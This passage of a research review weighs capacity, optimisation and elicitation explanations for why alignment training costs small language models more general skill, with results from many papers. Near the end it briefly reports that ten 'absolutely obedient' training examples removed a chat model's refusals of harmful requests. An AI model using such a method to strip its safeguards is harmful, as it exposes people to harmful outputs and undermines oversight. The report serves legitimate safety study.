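Marek and colleagues also trained 6M-parameter models on different mixtures of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. This approximately measures the unavoidable loss defined earlier, because joint training searches from the start for weights that suit both tasks. It gives an upper estimate, since training may have missed better weights.

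The first model had learned much less English than the second, so it had less to forget. Both networks have the same total capacity, and the first would presumably face the same trade-off if it were trained to the second model's level of English as well as learning Spanish. The experiment therefore supports the claim that what a model loses by learning something new depends on how much of the network earlier learning already uses. It doesn't suggest that short pretraining gives a better bilingual model.

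Marek and colleagues also varied the pretraining of a 6M model in finer steps and fine-tuned each version toward the same target loss on Spanish. With a weak penalty, every version reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, they forgot less, but the overtrained versions failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data.

Fragility explains this failure less well than it explains the damage in OLMo-1B. If a fragile network had plenty of spare capacity, training should still find weights that satisfy both the penalty and the target. But failing to find such weights within 100 passes doesn't prove that none exist. Long pretraining may have left the network in a region from which it learns slowly, and a strong penalty would slow it further.

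### Comparing sizes at equal pretraining loss

Marek and colleagues next compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss. Larger models forgot less English for the same progress in Spanish. The hypothesis predicts this result if models with equal loss have learned roughly the same amount, because the larger ones should then have more room left.

A smaller model needs more text to reach the same loss. In a made-up example, a 6M-parameter model might need 10 billion tokens to match a 24M-parameter model trained on 1 billion. That is about 1,700 tokens per parameter for the small model and 42 for the large one. Progressive sensitivity also predicts more forgetting in the small model, because it has trained on ten times as many tokens. Comparing models at the same loss therefore can't show whether the small model would forget more because its network is fuller or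 because long training has made it more fragile.

Holding something else constant creates different problems. At equal numbers of tokens, the smaller model has more text per parameter, and at equal tokens per parameter, the larger model has seen more text and knows more. The choice can reverse which model scores higher. Qi and colleagues tested their 1B and 4B models on maths problems after fine-tuning. With 80 billion pretraining tokens each, the 4B model solved 11.3% and the 1B model 12.1%. With 160 billion, the 4B model solved 22.0% and the 1B model 12.8%. These final scores don't measure forgetting, but they show that the apparent benefit of size can depend heavily on the length of pretraining.

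Testing the models with random noise could help separate the explanations. If Marek and colleagues' small models were as robust to noise as the larger models with equal loss, fragility would be a poor explanation for the small models' extra forgetting. Springer and colleagues tested three model sizes with noise, but they did not match the models by loss or measure their spare capacity.

### Replay mattered more than size

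Marek and colleagues then varied model size and pretraining length together. They pretrained models on educational web text and fine-tuned each on maths text until it reached a fixed loss. They expressed forgetting as lost pretraining. A value of 90% means the fine-tuned model predicts the web text as well as a model pretrained on 10% less text.

Without replay, larger models again forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Adding the penalty on real pretraining text removed most of the forgetting at all sizes and had a much larger effect than size did. Larger models still kept a small advantage. Most of the difference between sizes was therefore avoidable, as in Bethune and colleagues' experiments, and the difference that remained with replay is a better candidate for a true capacity limit.

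Forgetting also depended on the learning rate, even among 6M models that started fine-tuning with the same loss on English. A lower rate in fine-tuning and a higher rate in pretraining each reduced forgetting. Lower fine-tuning rates required proportionally more steps, but with replay the model could learn quickly at a high rate and still forget little.

The largest model in the study shows little sign of a capacity limit. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta's pretraining text isn't public, so they had the model generate replay text by prompting it with only the marker that opens a document. The output resembled ordinary pretraining text, such as the start of a medical paper or a computer program.

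Ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at Verilog but worse on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty on self-generated text almost eliminated that loss. A version of replay that trained the model to predict text from another developer's collection made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model also had to learn that text. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on the same text worked well.

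This 1B model is probably heavily overtrained, since Meta pretrained the 8B version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. The 1B model still had room to learn a good deal of Verilog. But the three tests might have missed losses elsewhere. For example, a network with no spare capacity could forget obscure facts without scoring lower on these tests.

### From Spanish to preferences

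Apart from the 205M model and the Llama model, the experiments used networks of up to 46M parameters. Marek and colleagues inferred how full each model was from its size and pretraining loss, without measuring how much information it had stored. "Close to saturation" therefore describes how the overtrained models behaved more than a measured amount of free storage.

The amount of text a model was trained on is a poor guide to how much of its capacity it has used. Even 20 tokens per parameter carry several times as much information as a network can store, yet the model trained at that ratio learned Spanish without forgetting.

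Learning Spanish, like learning any new language, also requires far more storage than learning a preference objective. The 160,000 preference labels considered earlier would take up at most 1.3% of the capacity of a 6M-parameter network that stores 2 bits per parameter. A model could have too little spare capacity to learn Spanish and still have room for those labels.

A 1B model would need to have almost no spare capacity before learning the same labels displaced anything. OLMo-1B, at 3,000 tokens per parameter, apparently had more capacity left than that, since Patil and colleagues could fine-tune it on the preferred answers with much less damage by changing the objective gradually. Long pretraining could still worsen the alignment tax in small models by making them fragile, in which case replay or gentler training could remove much of it.

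## Damage from optimisation instead of lack of capacity

Replay and gradual changes of objective protected some heavily overtrained models, which suggests that training causes much of the damage. According to this rival explanation, a small network has room for both its old skills and the new objective, but training takes a path that destroys some of the old skills, as in the earlier two-parameter example.

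### The existence argument

Nobody can search every setting of a network's weights, so the unavoidable loss, L_u, is impossible to measure directly. But a single good example can limit how large it is. Suppose that ordinary training produces weights θ₁ with alignment level a. If someone finds other weights θ₂ for a network of the same size such that

$$A(\theta_2) \ge a \quad\text{and}\quad L(\theta_2) < L(\theta_1)$$

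then at least L(θ₁) − L(θ₂) of the original loss was avoidable. Lack of capacity can't have forced that part of the loss, because the same number of parameters did better. The source of θ₂ doesn't matter. It could come from another fine-tuning method, from averaging two models or from a different pretraining run.

A repair is evidence of avoidable damage only if it preserves alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training lowers a model's test score from 62 to 55 and its rate of harmful answers from 40% to 5%. If a repair raises the score to 60 but also raises the rate of harmful answers to 25%, it doesn't show that the lost points were avoidable, since stopping the original training early might have had the same effect. If the score rises to 60 and the rate of harmful answers stays at 5%, at least five of the seven lost points were avoidable.

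The argument also applies to only one model size at a time. Avoidable damage in a small model can be explained without a lack of capacity, but small models must suffer more of this damage than large ones for it to explain why the tax shrinks with size.

### Forgetting at equal training loss

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1B models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates. They tested the models' older skills on six general tasks and compared the models at points where they fitted the fine-tuning examples equally well. Fine-tuning lowered all four models' scores on the general tasks, and higher learning rates lowered them more.

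They also measured how far each layer's features had moved. They found the k main directions of the layer's vectors before and after fine-tuning, then calculated the mean principal angle between the two sets:

$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(Q_{\text{base}}\,Q_{\text{FT}}^{\top}\right)$$

The rows of each Q are the main directions, and σ_i is the i-th singular value of the product. The angle is zero if the directions have not changed. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles, and most of the difference appeared early in fine-tuning.

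The explanation lies in what a single step does. A longer step rotates the features roughly in proportion to its length, but it has diminishing returns for the loss. In one dimension, a step of length s along a curve with slope g and curvature h lowers the loss by gs − hs²/2. The distance moved per unit of loss removed is therefore

$$\frac{s}{gs - hs^2/2} = \frac{1}{g - hs/2}$$

If g and h are both 1, the model moves 1.11 units per unit of progress with a step of 0.2 and 2 units with a step of 1, which is 1.8 times as far. Doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the step, because only their product appears in the formula. Rofin and colleagues saw something similar in OLMo 1, where starting from a sharper checkpoint had the same kind of effect as raising the learning rate.

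This experiment nearly provides the evidence needed for the existence argument, because each network could fit the new examples equally well with less forgetting. However, networks with equal training loss may not be equally aligned, and the comparison does not include performance on new instruction-following examples.

In a toy model from the same paper, the old task used features 23 to 66 of a simple network, and the new task used features 0 to 45. The new task had fewer training examples than the network had features, so many settings of the weights could fit those examples. Training with smaller steps preserved more of the features that only the old task needed. But the correct solution to the new task gives those features no weight, so a network that kept them had fitted the examples without fully learning the task. Low learning rates may similarly preserve a language model's old skills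 partly by teaching it less of the new task.

### From learning-rate decay to forgetting

Sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, connects this result to pretraining. On a curve with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training cannot settle there. In many networks, sharpness rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, which researchers call the edge of stability.

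Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the limit on sharpness from 2,000 to 20,000, so the model can move into a much sharper region. Fine-tuning at a given rate then does more damage. These numbers are illustrative, because the limit applies to plain gradient descent, while developers train language models with optimisers that rescale the step for each parameter.

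Computing exact sharpness takes too much compute for large models, so Rofin and colleagues measured how much random noise in the weights changed a model's predictions. They first checked this substitute measure on a 14M model. In five models with public checkpoints, the measure rose during pretraining. Two of these, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, were trained with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of pretraining and decayed at the end. In both, the measure stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

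A network that gradually fills up should forget more and more throughout the constant phase, so the timing favours the optimisation explanation. But a model's prediction loss often falls quickly during the decay phase, so the network might also be storing more then. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the link between decay and sharpness is partly correlational. Decay also can't be the whole cause, because Springer and colleagues' small models all finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more text were more fragile.

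### Flatter models forget less

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, deliberately made models flatter and then measured how much they forgot. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta = \tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the pretraining loss and κ is the curvature along the direction of fine-tuning. The formula leaves out the slope because it should be close to zero after long pretraining. Halving the curvature halves the forgetting, while halving the distance cuts it to a quarter.

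Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that reduces curvature. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance uphill, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Because SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for training, Watts and colleagues used it for only another 50 billion tokens on an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had already trained on 4 trillion. They trained a control model on the same extra text with the usual optimiser.

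The SAM model started with a slightly lower average benchmark score, 42.9 compared with 43.2. The researchers then fine-tuned both models to the same loss on each new dataset. The SAM model's benchmark score fell 31% less after training on MetaMath, a maths dataset, and 35% less after training on Tülu-3 instructions. SAM did not reduce forgetting after training on MusicPile, a collection of text about music.

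SAM also reduced the damage from 4-bit quantisation by 40%. Quantisation rounds a model's weights so that it needs less memory. Like random noise, it adds no new task, so displacement cannot explain the damage. A network with less spare capacity might suffer more from rounding, but the two models had almost the same score, so they probably stored similar amounts of information.

Experiments with smaller models give stronger evidence that forgetting was avoidable. After a 60M model had trained on 192 billion tokens, learning code raised its pretraining loss by 0.5 with the usual optimiser and 0.1 with SAM, at the same loss on code. SAM also reduced forgetting when Watts and colleagues compared 60M models that started with equal pretraining loss and reached the same target on the new task. Because these models were the same size, capacity can't explain why one forgot more. The experiments tested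 supervised fine-tuning but not preference training.

The researchers also varied the learning-rate schedule while keeping the amount of text fixed. Higher peak rates and shorter decay periods both reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse. This experiment is better causal evidence for Rofin and colleagues' chain than a comparison of existing checkpoints.

### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

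Developers can also repair the tax without changing how they pretrain the model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this for InstructGPT by combining each RLHF update with one that makes pretraining text more likely. In simplified form, training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{total}}] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}[\log \pi(x)]$$

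where r_total is the reward after the KL penalty and γ sets the weight of the pretraining text.

RLHF without this mixing lowered scores on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing greatly reduced these drops and raised the HellaSwag score above that of the original GPT-3, but the other three scores remained below GPT-3's. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. Mixing did not lower people's preference ratings, so much of the tax could be avoided without reducing alignment by that measure.

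One result from the smallest model fits the capacity explanation better. Most InstructGPT models gave more truthful answers than GPT-3, but the 1.3B model trained with mixing did slightly worse on a truthfulness test than GPT-3 of the same size. It may have had to give up some alignment to keep its old skills. But people preferred its answers to those of the 175B GPT-3, so it had clearly learned much of what preference training was meant to teach.

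### Averaging weights before and after RLHF

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to reduce the tax on OpenLLaMA-3B. They first tuned the model on conversations, then trained it on the preferences in Anthropic-HH. For the preference training, they mainly used a method that repeatedly generated 32 answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the answer with the highest reward. As reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while commonsense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

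The repair that worked best was also one of the simplest. It averages the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here θ₀ is the model before RLHF, θ is the model after it, and α is the share taken from the later model. The quadratic approximation above suggests why this can help. Keeping half of the change in the weights leaves a quarter of the forgetting but half of the alignment gain, if that gain is proportional to the distance moved.

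Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights. But these methods generally reduced the tax at the cost of some reward, which means much of the comparison cannot support the existence argument. Lin and colleagues recommend setting α to 0.2 and report no loss of alignment at that value, which is surprising because, by their formula, the averaged model keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made.

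Averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers gives clearer evidence, because it improved both the reward and the scores on older skills. The 3B model could therefore do better on both counts than it did with the weights ordinary RLHF had found. Lin and colleagues suggest that the early layers hold basic features that both kinds of task can use, and that averaging makes those features more varied.

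They then let the share vary between three blocks of layers and applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, which had already gone through preference training. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9. These gains are small, and the method did not remove the whole tax.

Replay was less reliable in these experiments, beating averaging only on reading comprehension even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. This is a weaker result than one might expect from Bethune and colleagues' experiments with 1% replay. Lin and colleagues point out that a small sample of a very large pretraining dataset may contain little text relevant to some skills.

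### Projecting safety gradients away from capabilities

Sun and colleagues modify the safety updates themselves. Their method, OGPSA, calculates the gradients of the loss on small sets of general examples, such as helpful answers and factual questions. It then removes the part of the safety gradient, g, that lies in the space these gradients span:

$$\tilde g = g - UU^{\top}g$$

The columns of U form an orthonormal basis for the space. As with PCGrad, a small step along the new gradient leaves the protected losses almost unchanged. But OGPSA removes helpful components as well as conflicting ones, so it may lose part of an alignment bonus.

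The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised safety training. Higher scores are better throughout. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions.

| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
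| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.5 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 72.0 | 0.8 |
| With weight averaging | 66.7 | 45.6 | 61.7 | 72.6 | 2.2 |
| With general data mixed in | 70.4 | 26.6 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 3.5 |
| With gradient projection | 87.4 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 73.2 | 3.6 |

Projection removed about four-fifths of the tax on IFEval and MMLU, and all of it on SimpleQA. The model lost three points on one safety test and almost seven on the other, so projection did not quite preserve alignment. Weight averaging and general data reduced safety far more, so their recovered scores are weak evidence about capacity. Projection recovered almost none of the loss on AdvGLUE, a test with deliberately misleading changes to the text.

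The result is stronger with DPO. Compared with ordinary DPO, projection raised this model's scores on all four safety tests and four of the six general ones. Its scores on the other two, MMLU and AdvGLUE, fell by less than a point.

The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. DPO cut the IFEval score from 67.3 to 41.2, and projection brought it back to 63.8. But the StrongReject score with projection was 12 points lower than under ordinary DPO, so less alignment training may account for part of the recovery.

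The directions that need protection also seem to change during training. When Sun and colleagues calculated them only once for the Qwen model, the SimpleQA score was no better than with ordinary DPO. Recalculating them every five steps prevented the drop in score.

### When a model may be full

Supporters of the capacity explanation can accept all these results and reply that the models still had spare capacity. Repairs should fail once a model is saturated, as they did in Marek and colleagues' overtrained 6M model, which could not learn Spanish without getting worse at English. The dispute is then about how many ordinary models are saturated.

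If longer pretraining uses up a model's spare capacity, a repair that adds no parameters, such as SAM, should help less as pretraining continues. In Watts and colleagues' 60M models, SAM instead helped more as pretraining increased from 12 to 192 billion tokens. The longest run used 3,200 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio, so these models apparently still had spare capacity at that point. They could still have run out at the much higher ratio of Marek and colleagues' model.

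A model that learns little from new training has not necessarily run out of capacity. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4B model on maths for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then trained both versions with reinforcement learning. The 32-pass version started with a slightly higher average score but finished at 14.9, compared with 17.0 for the 2-pass version. The 32-pass version also had larger gradients during reinforcement learning, yet its weights changed less.

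Averaging the 32-pass model's weights equally with the base model's before reinforcement learning raised the final score to 17.0. The averaged model had the same number of parameters, so lack of capacity did not cause the 32-pass model's failure to improve. Slow learning is therefore weaker evidence of saturation. Marek and colleagues have better support for their case, because they also failed to find a good solution when they trained models on both languages from the start.

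Extra parameters could also help in a way that falls between the two explanations. A larger network probably has many more parameter settings that satisfy both objectives, so ordinary training may be more likely to find one near its starting point. The tax would then shrink with size because of the extra parameters, but the loss in small models would still be avoidable and so would not be displacement.

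### Whether small models suffer more damage

In the quadratic approximation, optimisation damage is greater in small models if they are sharper or if their weights move further during alignment.

The evidence on sharpness does not clearly favour this explanation. Watts and colleagues trained models of 20M, 60M and 150M parameters at about 800 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on code. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) reduced forgetting more in the two larger models than in the smallest. If excess sharpness were the main reason small models forget more, we would expect SAM to help the smallest model most.

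The edge-of-stability limit may even imply more damage in larger models, not less. Developers often pretrain larger models at lower learning rates, which allow greater sharpness. In Bethune and colleagues' experiments, the larger models' lower peak rate raises the limit from 2,000 to about 6,700. But the fine-tuning rate was a fixed fraction of the peak rate, so its product with the limit was the same at every size. By this rough calculation, all sizes were equally at risk, yet the smaller models forgot more. If all sizes shared one fine-tuning rate, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment, the larger models would be at greater risk.

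Differences in pretraining length could reverse this. In Watts and colleagues' 60M models, sharpness along the fine-tuning direction grew with the amount of pretraining text, and developers often train small models on more text per parameter. The best learning rate might also depend on the combination of model size and pretraining length. If so, any rule that sets it by size alone would put some models at a disadvantage.

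Alignment training may also have to move a small model's weights further. Canale's pilot implied that small models need more examples to reach the same alignment target. At the same curvature, moving the weights twice as far would cause four times the forgetting. Unstable training could also move the weights further without improving alignment. Bai and colleagues found small models harder to keep stable, though they did not measure how far the weights moved.

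Sun and colleagues provide a more direct test with three sizes of Qwen2.5. The table compares ordinary DPO with DPO plus gradient projection.

| Model | Safety (StrongReject): before | DPO | With projection | Instructions (IFEval): before | DPO | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 38.4 | 74.8 | 80.0 | 22.6 | 16.1 | 22.4 |
| 3B | 43.1 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 54.7 | 52.5 | 52.9 |
| 7B | 44.8 | 63.6 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 63.4 |

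Under ordinary DPO, the tax on IFEval shrinks with model size, from 6.5 points at 0.5B to 2.2 at 3B and 1.1 at 7B. With projection, the taxes are 0.2, 1.8 and 0.9 points, so the smallest model no longer has the largest tax. Safety is also higher with projection at every size. In this case, the size pattern came mainly from avoidable damage to the 0.5B model.

The pattern does not appear throughout the experiment. Under ordinary DPO, the tax on MMLU was less than a point at every size. Under supervised fine-tuning, the tax on IFEval was 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points from the smallest model to the largest, so it did not shrink steadily with size. Ordinary DPO also raised the 0.5B model's safety score by 36 points, about twice the gain for the larger models, so the smallest model may have lost more because it changed more. The comparison does not include any tax from the general post-training that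 all three models had already gone through.

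## Hidden skill brought out by alignment training

Under both the capacity and optimisation explanations, small models lose more skill from alignment training than large ones do. The elicitation explanation does not require this difference. If alignment training brings out more hidden skill in large models, that gain could mask a loss as big as the one in small models.

### How a gain can hide a loss

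Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment training takes 3 points off the general test scores of both a small model and a large one. Suppose it also brings out hidden skill that adds 1 point to the small model's score and 5 points to the large model's.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | −3 | −3 |
| Elicitation gain | +1 | +5 |
| Measured change | −2 | +2 |

The small model has a tax of 2 points and the large one a bonus of 2, although training damaged both equally. Someone who saw just the measured changes might conclude that only the large model had room for the new objective.

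Putting a few solved examples in the prompt could reveal the hidden loss. The examples show a base model what kind of answer to give, so they bring out some of its hidden skill before alignment training. If they bring out all of it, training has none left to bring out, and both models should score 3 points lower after alignment.

### Zero-shot and few-shot scores

The large models that Bai and colleagues trained improved zero-shot but not few-shot after alignment training, as elicitation predicts. If alignment had also removed 3 points of skill, their few-shot scores should have dropped by about 3 points, but they stayed about the same. The 13B and 52B models therefore seem to have lost little skill on average. Elicitation explains their zero-shot gain well, but it doesn't explain why they lost so much less skill than small models did.

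The solved examples may have brought out only part of the base models' hidden skill. RLHF could then have added a few points to few-shot scores and offset a real loss, though the gain and the loss would have had to be almost equal. An average over seven tests can also hide losses on some of them. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which measures factual recall.

Bai and colleagues' coding experiment gives more direct evidence of elicitation. They applied the usual RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness to models already fine-tuned on Python code, using feedback data that contained hardly any code. The large models still got better at HumanEval, a test of writing functions that match a description, while the small ones got worse. Prompting the original code model with a couple of examples worked slightly better than RLHF, so the large model already had the skill.

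The 52B model was still better after RLHF when both versions had 100 attempts per problem and each used its best sampling settings. RLHF therefore did more than make the model's occasional correct answers more frequent. If that were its only effect, the original model would normally catch up when given many attempts.

### A prompt that changed no weights

An earlier experiment at Anthropic found a similar pattern across model sizes on code, without any alignment training. Askell, Bai and colleagues wrote a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). They put this prompt before coding problems from HumanEval and a similar test, QuixBugs, and compared the scores with and without it. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the 13B and 52B models noticeably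 better.

The prompt changed no weights, so it could not have displaced anything or caused damage through optimisation, and removing it would restore the small models' old scores. In the identity used earlier, both kinds of loss are therefore zero at every size, and the elicitation term is negative in small models and positive in large ones.

Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confuses small models. It is 4,600 words long, fills more than half of the models' 8,192-token context window, and is not needed to solve the problem. A small network may be worse at ignoring it. One could call this a shortage of capacity, though of computation in a single pass rather than of storage.

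Some of the tax that Bai and colleagues found after RLHF may have the same cause, since RLHF also trains a model to act as an assistant, and small models may do this badly. But RLHF changes the weights, so their small models could also have lost skills.

The size pattern did not appear on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. There the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no significant dependence on model size. Askell and colleagues also trained models to behave without the prompt as they had behaved with it, a method they call context distillation. It minimises

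$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. This also caused a small tax on Lambada at every size. The formatting of the test questions changed the scores much more than the prompt did, so small differences on this test are weak evidence for any explanation.

### When the smallest models gain most

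If larger models have more hidden skill, they should gain more from the same training. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) made the Tülu models by fine-tuning four sizes of Meta's LLaMA on a mixture of instructions and answers, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models. The larger models gained less. The table shows the change from each base model, in points.

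| Test | Solved examples in prompt | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0 | +13.3 | +7.0 | +3.1 | +0.5 |
| Codex-Eval (code) | 0 | +8.6 | +7.3 | +5.2 | +2.5 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 1 | +5.1 | +2.4 | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 3 | +5.5 | +4.0 | +2.4 | −3.7 |
| GSM (school maths) | 8 | +15.0 | +26.0 | +17.0 | +9.0 |

The average gain falls from 9.5 points at 7B to 1.6 at 65B. On the two zero-shot tests, where elicitation should matter most, the gain falls with each increase in model size. The results also fit poorly with the capacity explanation, because the largest model got worse at reasoning while the smallest got better. Wang and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may make a model forget abilities it already had.

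These results are consistent with elicitation if hidden skill first rises with model size and then falls. Hidden skill is the difference between what a model can do and what it shows, both of which grow with size. A 13M model has little skill, hidden or otherwise, while a 65B model may already show most of what it can do when asked directly. Bai and colleagues trained models as small as 13M parameters, whereas the smallest Tülu model has 7B.

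Comparing models of about the same size supports this. LLaMA-2 7B, which Meta pretrained on twice as much text as the first LLaMA 7B, gained 7.4 points on MMLU, compared with 13.3 for the older model, but ended with a higher score. At 13B, the newer model gained 0.3 points and the older one 7.0. A better base model can apparently shrink the gain without being larger. The pattern does not hold for maths, where the newer 7B model gained 25 points and the older one 15.

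Some of the gains may come from new skills that the models learned in training. The small models improved greatly at maths even though the prompt already included eight solved examples. When Wang and colleagues trained the 13B model on step-by-step reasoning alone, its maths score rose from 14.5 to 40.0. Small models may have had more to learn from the data.

A newer comparison also found that the gain shrinks with size. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested 16 models from 0.6B to 1 trillion parameters and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On a set of 500 maths problems, instruction tuning raised a 3B Llama's score from 29.0% to 67.2%, but raised the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2's only from 93.8% to 94.2%. Kimi-K2 had almost no room to improve, which explains part of the difference.

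Munjal and colleagues sampled the base models' answers by starting them from different likely first words. With this method, even a 0.6B base model solved 86.5% of school maths problems without examples, so small models can also have a good deal of skill that doesn't normally show. The 70B Llama 3 scored 32.7 points lower after instruction tuning when the prompt held no examples, but only 3.9 points lower with eight. Most of the apparent loss was therefore skill that the model still had but did not show without examples.

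The tuned models were not run with the special sampling method, so the comparison favours the base models. The measured gap also depended on the grading program. On the 500 problems, the 14B Qwen3 model scored 10.8 points below its base version with one program and only 0.8 points below with another.

### Counting gains and losses separately

A total score cannot separate a gain from a loss, but researchers can do so by following individual questions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* counts the share of questions that go from right to wrong as forgetting, and the share that go from wrong to right as a gain. It then subtracts the changes that lucky guesses would produce. For questions with k options, the share that would go from right to wrong by chance is

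$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

where the two a terms are the accuracies before and after training. The first factor estimates how many questions the model got right by guessing, and the second is the chance of getting such a question wrong afterwards. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions both before and after training, and 8% of the questions change in each direction. Guessing accounts for 5.3%, so the model really lost 2.7% and gained 2.7%, although its score did not move.

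Under the elicitation explanation, larger models should forget as much as small ones and gain more. After instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, the larger ones tended to forget less and gain less, though one sentence in the paper describes the gains as growing with size. The smaller gains do not fit the idea that elicitation drives the size pattern. The capacity explanation is one of several that could account for the reduced forgetting.

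The gains were largest in maths, and forgetting was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge. The paper attributes the gains mainly to better elicitation. It cautions that some of the forgetting may be failed elicitation, because a question counts as forgotten if the model stops giving the right answer, even if the knowledge is still in its weights.

### Teaching a skill or revealing it

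The elicitation explanation is closely related to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method does not determine whether post-training brought out an existing capability or created a new one. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the starting model may only make existing behaviour more likely.

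In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) checked how highly a base model ranked each token that its tuned version chose, given the same preceding text. After LoRA tuning, which trains a small adapter, the two models usually agreed. They differed mainly in the first 5% of each sentence, so LoRA had mostly taught the model how to begin, and the rest followed from what it already knew.

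Tuning all the weights changed token choices throughout each sentence and made the answers worse. Models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual and useful answers than models with all their weights tuned on 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, so part of this damage may come from a rate that suited only one of them.

Larger models changed less under both methods. This could mean that a large base model is already close to the behaviour that tuning is meant to produce, as in the elicitation explanation. But a model that changes less should also forget less, so the smaller change could explain the smaller loss in large models without any hidden gain.

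The program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured give some support to the idea that training elicits hidden skill in the largest model. A program of only 4,358 bits brought the 32B model within about six points of the best school-maths score they could get from it, while the 3B model needed a vastly longer program to reach its own best score. Skill may be easier to bring out of large models, even if small ones also have some hidden skill.

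Their tests of post-trained models suggest that post-training both brings out existing skill and teaches new skill. It made the 7B model's maths skill much easier to reach. The base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score, whereas after post-training, programs of more than about 10,000 bits barely helped. Post-training also raised the best maths score they could get from the 3B model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. The post-training data included training problems for the same test, which may account for some of this rise.

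### Lost facts that come back

A model may also keep a skill after alignment but stop showing it, which resembles *CapTrack*'s distinction between competence and default behaviour. Bai and colleagues saw a simple case when they measured gender bias. Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, although they could surely still produce such words.

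Zheng, Cai and colleagues named this kind of loss spurious forgetting in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got nearly 100% right when they did this within the first 150 steps of training, and 96% at the end. Since the facts were random, the model could not have worked out one half from the other, so the answers must still have been in its weights while it was getting nine out of ten wrong.

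Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect on alignment itself. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that told it to be absolutely obedient, and its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then raised the rate to about 99%.

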